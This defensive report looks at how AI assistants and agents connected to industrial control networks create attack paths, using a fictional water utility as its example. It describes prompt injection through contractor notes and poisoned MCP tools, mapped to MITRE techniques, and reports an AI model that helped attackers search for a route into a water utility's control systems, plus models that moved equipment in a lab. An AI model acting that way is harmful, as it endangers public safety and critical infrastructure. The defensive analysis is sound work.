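# Attack Paths from AI Tools into Industrial Control Networks, and the Controls and Rules That Address Them

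## Industrial control networks and the AI tools connected to them

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the turbines of a power station, or the ovens and conveyors of a factory. Office IT handles information, so its failures mostly waste time and money, whereas an OT failure can burst a water main or injure somebody. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, utilities and manufacturers have begun to connect their plants to tools built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Many of these tools run on a cloud provider's servers. They help staff make sense of their equipment more quickly, but they also give attackers another possible route to it. How useful that route is to an attacker depends largely on where the tool sits in the network and whether it can change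 anything there.

### From the sensor to the control room

The rest of this report uses a fictional water utility as its example. The utility has two treatment plants, 40 pumping stations and 12 operators. At one of the stations, a sensor measures the pressure in the outgoing pipe and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint) and speeds the pump up or slows it down. It repeats this loop many times a second without human input. If the link to the control room fails, the PLC normally keeps using the last setpoint it received.

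One layer up, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects readings from all the controllers and shows them on the operators' screens. An operator who wants more pressure before the morning peak types a new setpoint, and the SCADA system sends it to the PLC. Permission to do this is called write access, which also covers changing a controller's program or any other plant state. The SCADA system also sends 2,000 measurements a minute to a historian, a database that stores time-stamped plant data. Much of the appeal of an AI tool is that 12 people cannot look through the resulting 2.88 million values a day.

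Office security usually prioritizes keeping information secret, while plant engineers put physical safety and availability first, because a town needs water at every hour and stopping a process abruptly can be dangerous. A software update that needs a restart may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. A security product that blocks suspicious commands might also block one needed to keep a tank from overflowing.

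Few industrial operators are confident that they could rely on manual control for long. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed 696 practitioners in 2026. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they could run their critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. In the past year, 34% had suffered an incident, and 72% of those incidents caused downtime. The share reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13%, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. Claroty, a vendor of OT security products, put the average downtime at three days in *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has...* (2026). The two samples differ, but if both figures are roughly right, the average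 outage lasts longer than most plants are sure they could run by hand.

### The Purdue levels and the buffer zone

Engineers commonly describe these layers with the Purdue model, which sorts industrial systems into levels. The utility's pumps, valves and sensors are at level 0, and its PLCs are at level 1. The SCADA system and its screens are at level 2. Level 3 holds systems that serve a whole site, such as the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with email, billing and planning.

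A well-built network has a demilitarised zone (DMZ) between levels 3 and 4. All permitted traffic must pass through this buffer, and no connection runs straight across it. The historian sends a copy of its data to a second database in the DMZ, and office staff query the copy. An engineer working from home logs in to a relay machine in the DMZ and opens a separate session from there into the plant. Firewalls on both sides allow only connections on an approved list. An intruder who has taken over an office computer must therefore still get past another machine and another firewall before reaching the historian.

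The separation matters because the two networks have different weaknesses. Office computers open emails and web pages from strangers, so break-ins often start there. Many controllers use industrial protocols from a time when only trusted machines shared the network, and they carry out commands from any machine that can reach them, including an attacker's.

In practice, networks are often much less separated than the diagram shows. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). OT devices often share a segment with other company equipment. IT and OT also share some login credentials. Muncaster notes that in the SANS survey, theft or misuse of these shared credentials tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident, at 31% each. An AI tool that needs plant data will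 often be connected to a network that is already only partly separated.

### Models, assistants and agents

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text. It takes some text, called the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and some answers will be fluent but false. Engineers used to PLCs, which give the same output for the same inputs and internal state, will need time to adjust to this.

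An AI assistant is a tool built on such a model that answers questions from staff or proposes actions to them. Often only a thin program runs on the operator's computer. It sends the question and any plant data needed to answer it to the provider's servers in an API (application programming interface) call. An API call is a request from one program to another, with fixed formats for the request and the reply. Traffic of this sort from an organisation's network to an outside AI service is called AI API egress. It carries prompts and data out and brings model replies back in.

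An AI agent carries out actions by calling other software. The surrounding application gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model can reply with a request to run one of them, such as "fetch the pressure at station 17 for the last 24 hours". The application runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished. The model can reach the plant only through the application, which is ordinary software and can refuse any call.

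For a while, each such connection needed custom code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. A small program called an MCP server connects to a system such as the historian and publishes a list of functions that any application supporting the standard can use. A server for the historian might offer a function that fetches readings, while one for the SCADA system might offer a function that changes a setpoint. The two functions look much alike in the model's prompt, where each appears as a name, a description and a few inputs, but only the second can change the flow of water. A vendor could give a read-only tool write access by adding one function to the server's list.

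In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, which can make the model act on them as if its user had given them. This works because the operator's question, the developer's instructions and the retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from data. For example, a contractor's maintenance note could contain an instruction to the AI. When an operator asks for a summary of the week's notes, that instruction enters the prompt and the model may follow it. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the assistant will later read, and doesn't have to break into any system. The likely damage from a read-only tool is a false answer or leaked data, but a tool with write access could also issue a command.

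### Reading, proposing and acting

It is most useful to group AI tools in a plant by what they can do to the process, and nearly all of them fall into three groups.

- **Read and explain.** The tool answers questions such as why the pressure at station 17 fell at three in the morning. AVEVA, which makes the widely used PI historian, offers an assistant of this kind. So, in effect, is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot once somebody pastes exported plant data into it, whether or not the security team knows.
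- **Propose an action.** The tool suggests lowering the setpoint at station 17 overnight, and a person decides. Siemens's Industrial Copilot does something similar for programming: it drafts PLC code, which an engineer reviews before loading it onto a controller.
- **Carry it out.** The tool changes the setpoint itself. This is older than the current wave of assistants. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an AI system control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. That system learned by trial and error in simulation and was not a language model.

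The fictional utility's assistant runs in the cloud, reads the historian and can only propose pump setpoints. An operator who agrees with a proposal enters it on the SCADA screen. The protection this step gives depends on how carefully the operators review proposals. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness, so a team of 12 can keep two or three on duty at a time. If they come to accept every proposal unread, the assistant effectively controls the pumps.

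Some suppliers want to remove the human step. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) states that scaling AI requires moving from workflows with a person in the loop to "machine-to-machine decisioning". Cisco sells the networks these machines would use to communicate. Government agencies have been more cautious.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The main government guidance on the subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), published on December 3, 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It creates no legal duty, and its disclaimer states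 that "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". Its four principles ask owners and operators to understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the operational technology (OT) task at hand, set up governance and testing, and embed oversight and failsafe practices in the systems (the introduction calls these "safety and security practices"). NSA (2025) summarizes the second principle as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. BP, several Australian infrastructure operators and five technology suppliers, including Cisco and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the text.

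The agencies also place AI uses on the Purdue levels. The right-hand column below sorts those uses by what the tool does.

| Purdue level | AI uses that CISA lists | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors supply data for training models | Nothing; the level is a data source |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models in some PLCs, for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a safe state | Reads, and sometimes acts within one controller |
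| 2: local supervision | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble in SCADA data and alert operators | Reads |
| 3: site-wide systems | Maintenance forecasts from historian data; recommendations to operators | Reads or proposes |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents for business workflows; analysis of OT data; threat detection and automated defence | Reads or proposes; acts in the case of automated defence |

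Predictive models, trained on numerical data for one narrow job, are the most common AI at levels 0 to 3 in this scheme. CISA and its partners write that language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, since a model can produce a plausible but false reading or cause.

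The fictional utility's assistant fits the Purdue model badly. Its data comes from level 3, its proposals concern controllers at level 1, and the AI runs on outside servers that have no level, because the Purdue model describes a company's own networks. A diagram that lists the assistant under "business applications" would correctly show who uses it but leave out most of what matters for security.

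### How widespread the tools are

Estimates of AI adoption vary with who runs the survey and what counts as AI. Claroty and Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 business and technology leaders in 16 industries, and 70% said their operational environments used AI. Cisco and Sapio surveyed over 1,000 OT decision-makers in 21 sectors and found that 61% of the organisations ran AI in live operations and only 20% considered their deployments mature, according to RCR Wireless (2026).

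Cisco's survey included over 175 respondents from utilities in 19 countries. Of these, 17% described their AI deployment as mature, 45% as broad, across multiple sites, and 23% as early; the other 15% were exploring or piloting AI. These answers add up to 100%, so every utility in the sample was at least exploring AI. Every firm also had annual revenue above $100 million, which a water utility with 12 operators is unlikely to reach, so the figures are a poor guide to AI adoption at small utilities.

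Staff shortages, like vendors, push organisations towards AI tools. Muncaster reports that a third of the organisations in the SANS survey of 696 practitioners were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for a lack of staff.

SANS asked a narrower question in a separate survey, which it announced in *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) and presented jointly with the security vendor OPSWAT. *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 37% of organisations in that survey had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. This is probably the better measure of AI close to the equipment, since Claroty's wording would also cover a chatbot that summarises shift reports. All these figures combine predictive models and language models, so they do not show how many plants have an assistant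 like the fictional utility's.

Agents are rarer, at least in OT cybersecurity, the one area with figures. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a Nozomi Networks press release, reports that 5.0% of survey respondents had agents in production and 16.2% were piloting them. Takepoint Research ran the survey, which Nozomi Networks and another security vendor sponsored, and the press release gives no sample size.

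Write access is more common than the agencies' table suggests. Among the operational AI deployments in the SANS survey on AI threats, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Since the 37% includes pilots, this probably means fewer than one organisation in ten. For another 26% of deployments, respondents did not know whether the AI could write to the control system. Markovic relays the SANS report's explanation that such a system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and that none of the three parties documents what the combination can do. Few owners have worked this out themselves. In the Takepoint survey, only 11.9% had formally identified and then reviewed which of their AI's decisions could directly affect the physical process, the safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

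## Listing the AI tools and tracing their connections

Owners need a list of their AI tools before they can review what those tools could do to the plant. The list is likely to contain surprises, even in closely regulated industries. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, includes AI tool access among the problems that staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US grid regulator, raised after that year's audits.

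CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to listing ordinary OT equipment, is a good starting point. The owner decides who is responsible and which sites to cover, inspects the plant in person, surveys the network, and records a set of details for each item. CISA prioritizes 14 details, including the manufacturer, network address, operating system and open ports. These work well for a physical controller, but a chatbot used in a browser would appear only as the laptop somebody opened it on. In its later guidance on AI, CISA asks operators to inventory AI components and anything that relies on them, but doesn't specify which details to record.

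Seven more fields supply most of the missing information. The owner is a named employee who can answer for the tool and have it switched off. The account is the login the tool uses. The model host field records the company whose servers run the model and the country where it is based, since a foreign supplier may have to follow its own government's orders. "Data read" means what the tool takes in during normal use, while "systems reachable" means everything that its account and its place in the network would let it open. These can differ widely. For example, an assistant that reads only pressures may have a login that opens the whole historian. Write access can be yes, no or unknown, and entering "unknown" is much safer than entering a "no" that nobody has checked. The last field lists the outside addresses that the tool contacts, which whoever writes the firewall rules will need.

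### Where to look, and in what order

The approved assistants are a sensible place to start because they already have contracts and project files. At the fictional utility, one security engineer does the inventory. The engineer looks up the permissions of the pump assistant's account in the historian rather than copying them from the project file, because people often widen permissions to get a new system working and then forget to narrow them again.

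The engineer next lists AI features inside products that the utility already owns, such as the SCADA software or the maintenance planner. According to CISA, some OT devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. To find these features, the engineer checks the release notes and settings pages for each product on the existing equipment list. The engineer also lists features that are turned off, since an update may turn them on.

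Engineering laptops deserve more attention than office computers because they hold the PLC programs and the software that loads them onto the controllers. A chatbot in a browser tab gets only what somebody types, pastes or uploads. A browser extension may be able to read every page the engineer opens, including a SCADA screen. A desktop agent can also open files, click and type.

An agent of this kind can inherit its user's session. When an engineer logs in to the utility's remote-access portal, the portal checks the password and the code from the engineer's phone, then opens a session. It treats anything sent through that session as the engineer's own work, so an agent operating the same browser or desktop needs no password, and the portal logs the agent's actions under the engineer's name. MBT Magazine's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an undated opinion article, calls this "shadow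 AI access". Cyolo, which sells remote-access software for industrial sites, makes nearly the same argument in *AI Agents in OT* (2026).

The magazine illustrates the risk with two invented cases. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow laptop, and it deletes "unused" files that turn out to be archived production records on a shared drive. In the other, a technician follows an agent's advice to remove a software update, which reopens a security hole. Only the first case concerns inherited access, since the technician removed the update herself and a read-only chatbot could have given the same advice. The cases are invented, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens, but inherited access follows from how login sessions work. The inventory's "systems reachable" and "write access" entries for an agent with inherited access should therefore match everything its user can reach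 and change.

Integrators, the outside firms that design and program control systems, are harder to check. They may use AI on their own computers, which the utility's logs don't cover, while holding copies of its PLC programs and logins to its network. In Claroty's survey of 2,000 leaders, 75% had suffered at least one operational incident related to third-party access, and 49% monitored third-party connections only partially or not at all. The engineer has to ask each integrator directly. NCSC (2025), the UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance on keeping a record of OT systems, is also meant for integrators and device makers, so the utility can cite it when asking.

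The engineer leaves unapproved use until last because it takes the most tact. *Managing Shadow AI and IT in Industrial Settings* defines shadow AI as the use of unauthorized tools, agents or platforms that bypass a company's policies or oversight. Low-code platforms, on which almost anyone can build an agent, help it spread between teams. A ban with penalties will mostly lead people to hide their use. Asking staff what they use the tool for is more productive, because they usually turn to a workaround when the approved software is slow or missing.

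### What each discovery method misses

No single source of information covers all of these tools.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Paid subscriptions and add-on modules | Free accounts, trials, features included at no extra charge |
| DNS logs | Which machine looked up an AI provider's name, and when | Encrypted lookups, AI traffic sent to a vendor's own address, laptops on other networks |
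| Proxy logs | Destination, time, volume and often the user | The text of encrypted requests, connections that bypass the proxy |
| Software inventories | Installed programs and sometimes browser extensions | Websites, and new features inside a known program |
| Vendor questionnaires | Embedded AI and model hosts | Features the vendor adds after answering, suppliers it doesn't know well itself |
| Interviews | Habits, pasted data, use of personal phones | Whatever people forget or prefer not to admit |

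DNS translates names, such as an AI provider's domain name, into numeric addresses. Its logs are a good first check because the engineer can search a month of them for known AI providers in an afternoon. However, some browsers encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside service, so the utility's DNS server has no record of them. The logs also don't show when a feature contacts its vendor's server and that server passes the request to a model provider.

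A proxy is a server that relays web traffic for other computers. Nearly all AI traffic is encrypted, so the proxy's log typically shows the destination and the amount of data but not the prompt. The utility could have the proxy decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again, but each computer would have to trust a certificate that the utility installs, and some programs refuse to connect this way. A photograph of a SCADA screen uploaded from someone's own phone would still leave no trace in the utility's logs, so only an interview is likely to reveal it.

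Scanning the network for unknown devices is riskier in a plant than in an office, because unexpected traffic can make an old controller hang. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, by ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), tells owners to ask whether active discovery is acceptable or whether they should only monitor traffic passively. The engineer at the fictional utility uses existing logs and copies of network traffic for levels 0 to 2, and scans only the office network.

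Answers to a vendor questionnaire go out of date quickly. A vendor can add features or change the model behind an existing feature, and Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a utility's change process may never detect the model change. The engineer therefore dates every answer and asks again after each major update. Continuous logging would catch more changes, but the engineer can complete a first inventory without it.

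In the SANS survey of industrial practitioners, only 13% said they could see the whole course of an attack across IT and OT. Muncaster reports that budget was the most common obstacle to better detection, named by 43%. A plant can still build an inventory cheaply from purchase records, existing logs and a few interviews.

### What to ask of vendors

Owners often do not know which of their products contain AI, although the vendors generally do. CISA and its partners therefore urge owners to demand explicit details of AI features, preferably in the contract. They also recommend asking for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components.

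The owner should ask the vendor where the model runs, because an SBOM alone won't establish this. CISA's minimum contents for an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software, so the list may include a library for calling a model without naming the company whose servers run it. The agencies also want a data usage policy that covers where the plant's data is stored, which paths it takes and how the vendor encrypts it. Many owners will also want the policy to rule out training on their data.

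Owners should also ask whether the product can run on site, or at least without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud. If it can, losing the connection won't disable it, and the owner has one fewer permanent connection to secure. The contract should also specify when AI features can be turned on or off, and let the operator control this. The operator doesn't really have that control if a vendor update can reset the setting. CISA also asks vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices might not cover this, since a model can give dangerous advice even when the surrounding software has no flaw.

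All of this is voluntary, and small utilities have little bargaining power. Muncaster reports that 58% of respondents to the SANS survey would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Only 20% had a fully working programme for managing third-party risk. A utility with 12 operators can't credibly threaten to leave its SCADA supplier over an unanswered questionnaire. Its best chance of getting answers is to ask before it signs a purchase contract or renews a support contract. If the vendor still won't answer, the inventory entry stays "unknown", and the utility should treat the tool as if the vendor had given the unfavourable answer.

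### Plant drawings and plant readings

The data an AI tool reads can be as sensitive as the equipment it controls. CISA and its partners identify two classes of OT data to protect. Engineering configuration data describes how a plant is built and controlled, and includes network diagrams, control logic, schematics and safety information. Ephemeral data is measurements such as pressures, flows and voltages, most of which are useful only briefly.

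Attackers value the configuration data because it is unlikely to change in five years and may stay valid for 20 or more, according to ASD's ACSC. The agency's example is knowing that address 1250 in a control system is a circuit breaker. With enough such details, an attacker can write malware for one specific plant and take their time testing it elsewhere. The plant's owner can change a leaked password in a minute, but won't redesign 40 pumping stations because a drawing leaked. The agency compares an adversary's deep knowledge of an OT system to prepositioning (gaining a foothold in a network for later use) and thinks it calls for a similar response.

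An attacker often doesn't need to enter the OT network to get this data. Copies may sit in email, on laptops, in the company's document system, or with vendors, consultants and insurers. To track them down, ASD's ACSC suggests asking, among other things, whether anything stops staff from uploading files to online storage or antivirus services. That question should also cover chatbots, because an engineer who pastes a PLC program into one to find a bug has sent a copy to the provider and may have no way to get it deleted. The AI inventory needs protection too, since CISA counts asset inventories as configuration data.

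Readings can reveal what a utility or its customers are doing, but an old reading, such as last week's pressure at station 17, is of little use to an attacker. The risk rises somewhat if a vendor trains a model on the readings, because the model can retain traces of them for much longer. According to Muncaster, the share of SANS survey respondents who reported theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31% in a year. Those figures cover theft by any route, and such a large increase may partly reflect a change in who answered.

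### The fictional utility's inventory

After three weeks, the engineer had the following list.

| Tool | Owner | Account | Model host | Data read | Systems reachable | Write access | Outside addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump assistant (approved) | Operations manager | Its own, read-only | AI provider's cloud | Pressures, flows, setpoints | Historian | No; proposes only | AI provider |
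| Failure forecasts in maintenance software | Maintenance manager | Software's own | Software vendor's cloud | Motor and vibration data | Maintenance database | No | Software vendor |
| Office assistant on five engineering laptops | IT manager | Staff work accounts | Office vendor's cloud | Email, documents, some plant drawings | Company document system | No | Same as for email |
| Desktop agent on one of those laptops | Engineering manager | Engineer's own login | AI provider's cloud | Open files and screens | SCADA system, PLCs, shared drives | Yes, through the engineer's session | AI provider |
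| Integrator's coding assistant | Engineering manager | Integrator's staff accounts | Unknown; question sent | PLC programs | PLCs, if used during remote support | Unknown | Not visible to the utility |
| Free chatbot (unapproved) | None yet | Personal accounts | Chatbot provider's cloud | Whatever staff paste | None directly | No | Chatbot's website |
| Alarm summaries in SCADA software | None yet | SCADA server's own | SCADA vendor's cloud | Alarms, names and descriptions of measuring points | All PLCs | Feature: no, says vendor. Account: yes | SCADA vendor's licence server |

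Nobody had recorded the connection in the last row. In January the SCADA vendor stated in the questionnaire that the product contained no AI, which was true at the time. An update in March added AI alarm summaries and turned them on by default. The new feature didn't stand out in the DNS logs because it used the same address as the software's daily licence check. A firewall rule from the system's installation allowed that traffic to reach the internet without passing through the DMZ.

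The engineer found the feature in May by sorting the firewall's records by volume. A licence check sends about 20 kilobytes a day, but the SCADA server was sending nearly 58 megabytes a day to the licence address. The feature sent an alarm list of about 200 kilobytes every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The traffic was encrypted, but its volume was still visible. The engineer phoned the vendor's support desk, which confirmed what the feature was. Two operators had noticed a new summary panel on their screens weeks earlier and assumed the utility had bought it.

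The vendor says the feature has no function for changing setpoints, but it runs under the SCADA server's account, which can send commands to every PLC. The engineer therefore recorded the vendor's claim and the account's permissions separately. The measuring-point descriptions are also configuration data, and two months' worth had already left the plant. Turning the feature off would stop further transfers but not recover the copies, so the engineer asked the vendor what it had stored and for how long.

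## Mapping the attack paths and rating them

An inventory shows what each tool can reach. To decide what to fix first, the owner also needs to know how a problem would spread from its starting point to the equipment. Six paths cover most of what can go wrong with an AI tool in a plant, and five of them involve an attacker.

| Path | Starting point | Boundary crossed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
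| Injected text | A note, document or web page that the tool reads | From outsiders' text into the tool's instructions, then from the tool into the control system | A harmful setpoint or other command |
| Stolen account or API key | A staff password, or a key left in a script | From outside into everything the account can open | Theft of data; commands, if the account has write access |
| Compromised AI service or connector | The provider's servers, or an MCP server | From a supplier into the plant, over an approved connection | False answers, copied data or commands, possibly at many customers at once |
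| Hidden channel | Malware already on a plant computer | From the plant to the internet, through an allowed AI address | Remote control of the malware; theft of data |
| Leaked plant data | Prompts, uploads and the provider's stored copies | From the plant to an outside company, and from there to an attacker | A better-prepared attack, perhaps years later |
| Error with no attacker | An ordinary request from staff | From what the user meant to whatever the tool's permissions allow | A wrong setpoint, a deleted file or a ruined controller |

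Some of these boundaries are firewalls, but others don't appear on any network diagram, such as the one an outsider's text crosses when a model reads a contractor's note.

At the fictional utility, the pump assistant is a poor target for injected text because it reads only numbers. The operations manager wants it to read the maintenance notes too, so it can connect a drop in pressure with last week's valve repair. Contractors write many of those notes, so the change would let outsiders put instructions in the model's input. The desktop agent on the engineering laptop already has this problem because it reads whatever the engineer opens.

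The damage from a stolen credential depends on the credential. The pump assistant uses a key to call the AI provider and a separate login to read the historian. A thief with the key could run up the utility's bill and perhaps read stored conversations, but couldn't reach the plant. The login opens the historian, but only from a machine that the firewalls let through. An attacker might prefer a staff password for the office assistant, which searches the company's documents and would find the plant drawings.

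An attacker can use a supplier's connection without stealing anything from the utility. An attacker who controlled the SCADA vendor's update system could have used the March update to deliver malicious code to a server that can command every PLC. Malware could also use the connection as a hidden channel, since the alarm summaries had passed through it for two months before the engineer noticed.

An AI tool can do damage without any attacker. Researchers at Forescout asked an AI agent to build a more capable attack program for a PLC in their own lab, and one of its attempts wrote to the wrong region of memory and permanently disabled the controller. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack one.

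### Describing the paths with ATLAS and ATT&CK

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains two public catalogues of attackers' behaviour, and describing an attack path from an AI tool to a pump usually requires both. ATT&CK for ICS (industrial control systems) covers attacks on plants, while *ATLAS* (2020), now at version 2026.07, covers attacks on AI systems. Both distinguish tactics, an attacker's goals at a given stage, from techniques, the ways of reaching those goals. Every entry has a code, so a utility, its monitoring vendor and a government agency can check that they mean the same tactic or technique.

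The contractor's note shows how the two fit together. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers the first step, leaving the note where an agent will retrieve it. The next step is indirect prompt injection, in which the model picks up the text from another source. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the attacker addresses the model. The attacker then uses the agent to run functions it can access, as MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes.

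From this point, the path maps to ATT&CK for ICS, because the function call has become an ordinary command to a control system. MITRE's "Unauthorized Message" covers commands that make equipment act outside its intended function or without the required preconditions. If the command changes a setpoint, "Modify Parameter" also applies.

Two other ATLAS entries cover cases that need different checks. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers a harmless tool, such as an MCP server, that an attacker alters after the owner installs it. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* includes tools that are already malicious when installed. Inspecting a tool before installation might reveal that it is malicious, but would not catch changes made later.

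| Path | ATLAS | ATT&CK for ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), prompt injection (AML.T0051), AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Command Message (T1692.001), Modify Parameter (T0836), Manipulation of Control (T0831) |
| Stolen account or key | Credential Access (tactic, AML.TA0013) | Valid Accounts (T0859) |
| Compromised service or connector | AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | Supply Chain Compromise (T0862) |
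| Hidden channel | Command and Control (tactic, AML.TA0014) | Standard Application Layer Protocol (T0869) |
| Leaked plant data | AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001), Exfiltration (tactic, AML.TA0010) | Theft of Operational Information (T0882) |
| Error with no attacker | None | None |

The last row is empty because both catalogues describe what adversaries do. A team that built its list of risks from the catalogues alone would leave out the failure Forescout encountered.

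The codes also change. Glexia, which republishes ATT&CK, shows that T1692.001 replaced T0855, an older code for unauthorised commands, so vendors' product sheets may still use the old code. The ICS codes above date from version 19. Version 20 came out on October 13, 2026, and according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) it added ICS techniques for execution and for command and control. The hidden-channel row is therefore the most likely to need revision. Anyone who records a code should record the version next to it.

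At the fictional utility, the engineer writes each path as a chain of coded steps and lists the control that would stop each step and the log that would record it. For the contractor's note, the engineer found no control or log for any step before the final command. The exercise also revealed a variant the engineer had not considered. In MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, instructions enter an assistant's memory and keep influencing it, so deleting the note might not end the attack.

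A technique's code does not show how likely the technique is. ATLAS gives a partial indication by labelling techniques feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. Prompt injection is labelled realized, but the label covers AI systems of every kind, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used prompt injection against a pumping station.

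### Attackers who bring their own AI

Most of the public evidence concerns attackers who use AI themselves, whether or not the victim has any. The best-documented case is the attack on the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the utility and 11 Mexican government organisations, according to *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* by Dragos, a firm that specialises in OT security. Another security firm, Gambit, recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on over 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

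The attacker used commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program with 49 modules. The techniques were all publicly known, but Claude could revise a tool within hours when something failed. In two days, it turned a basic system for controlling hijacked machines into a professional one.

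The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server with a gateway that passes data between the plant and the office systems, though nobody had asked it to look for OT. It recognised the gateway as a possible way into critical infrastructure, recommended it as a target and worked out that a single password protected it. Claude then compiled likely passwords from the vendor's documentation and details of the victim. It ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence of access to the control systems.

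A password the attacker could not guess was apparently enough to stop this attempt. Worryingly, someone who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems had a promising route to one within hours. AI tools often get their plant data from servers of this kind, so an intruder's model would probably identify the fictional utility's historian just as quickly.

A campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States is at an earlier stage. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who search internet scanning services for exposed controllers and use AI-generated scripts against them. The scripts pass for monitoring software and can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targets include all five S7 product lines, from the S7-200 to the S7-1500, and some safety controllers. The agencies released the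 advisory on August 19, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body.

The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and refining their tools to cause disruption later. The advisory names no group and gives no number of victims, so the campaign's size is hard to judge. It singles out owners whose integrators have remote access to PLCs, because these owners may not realise their controllers are exposed.

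In a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the testers gave leading AI models only the boundaries of the subnets, with no engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models met all eight objectives. In the last test they found the arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, also reports success in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model got from the network's perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

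The models also recovered from mistakes. One edited the wrong copy of the operators' screens, detected no change, and then found the right copy. The same model found a SCADA gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. If it had taken control of the gateway, it could have commanded all 14 devices while showing the operators false readings. An intruder could do much the same from the fictional utility's SCADA server.

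In the test, firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run, but the models often switched methods or found another route.

Eight objectives in a single laboratory are a small sample, and Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the defences. The company also has something to sell, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports its figure that its counter-AI playbooks cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in testing. The laboratory test is good evidence that current models can carry out such an attack on a realistic network, but it can't show how often they would succeed against working plants.

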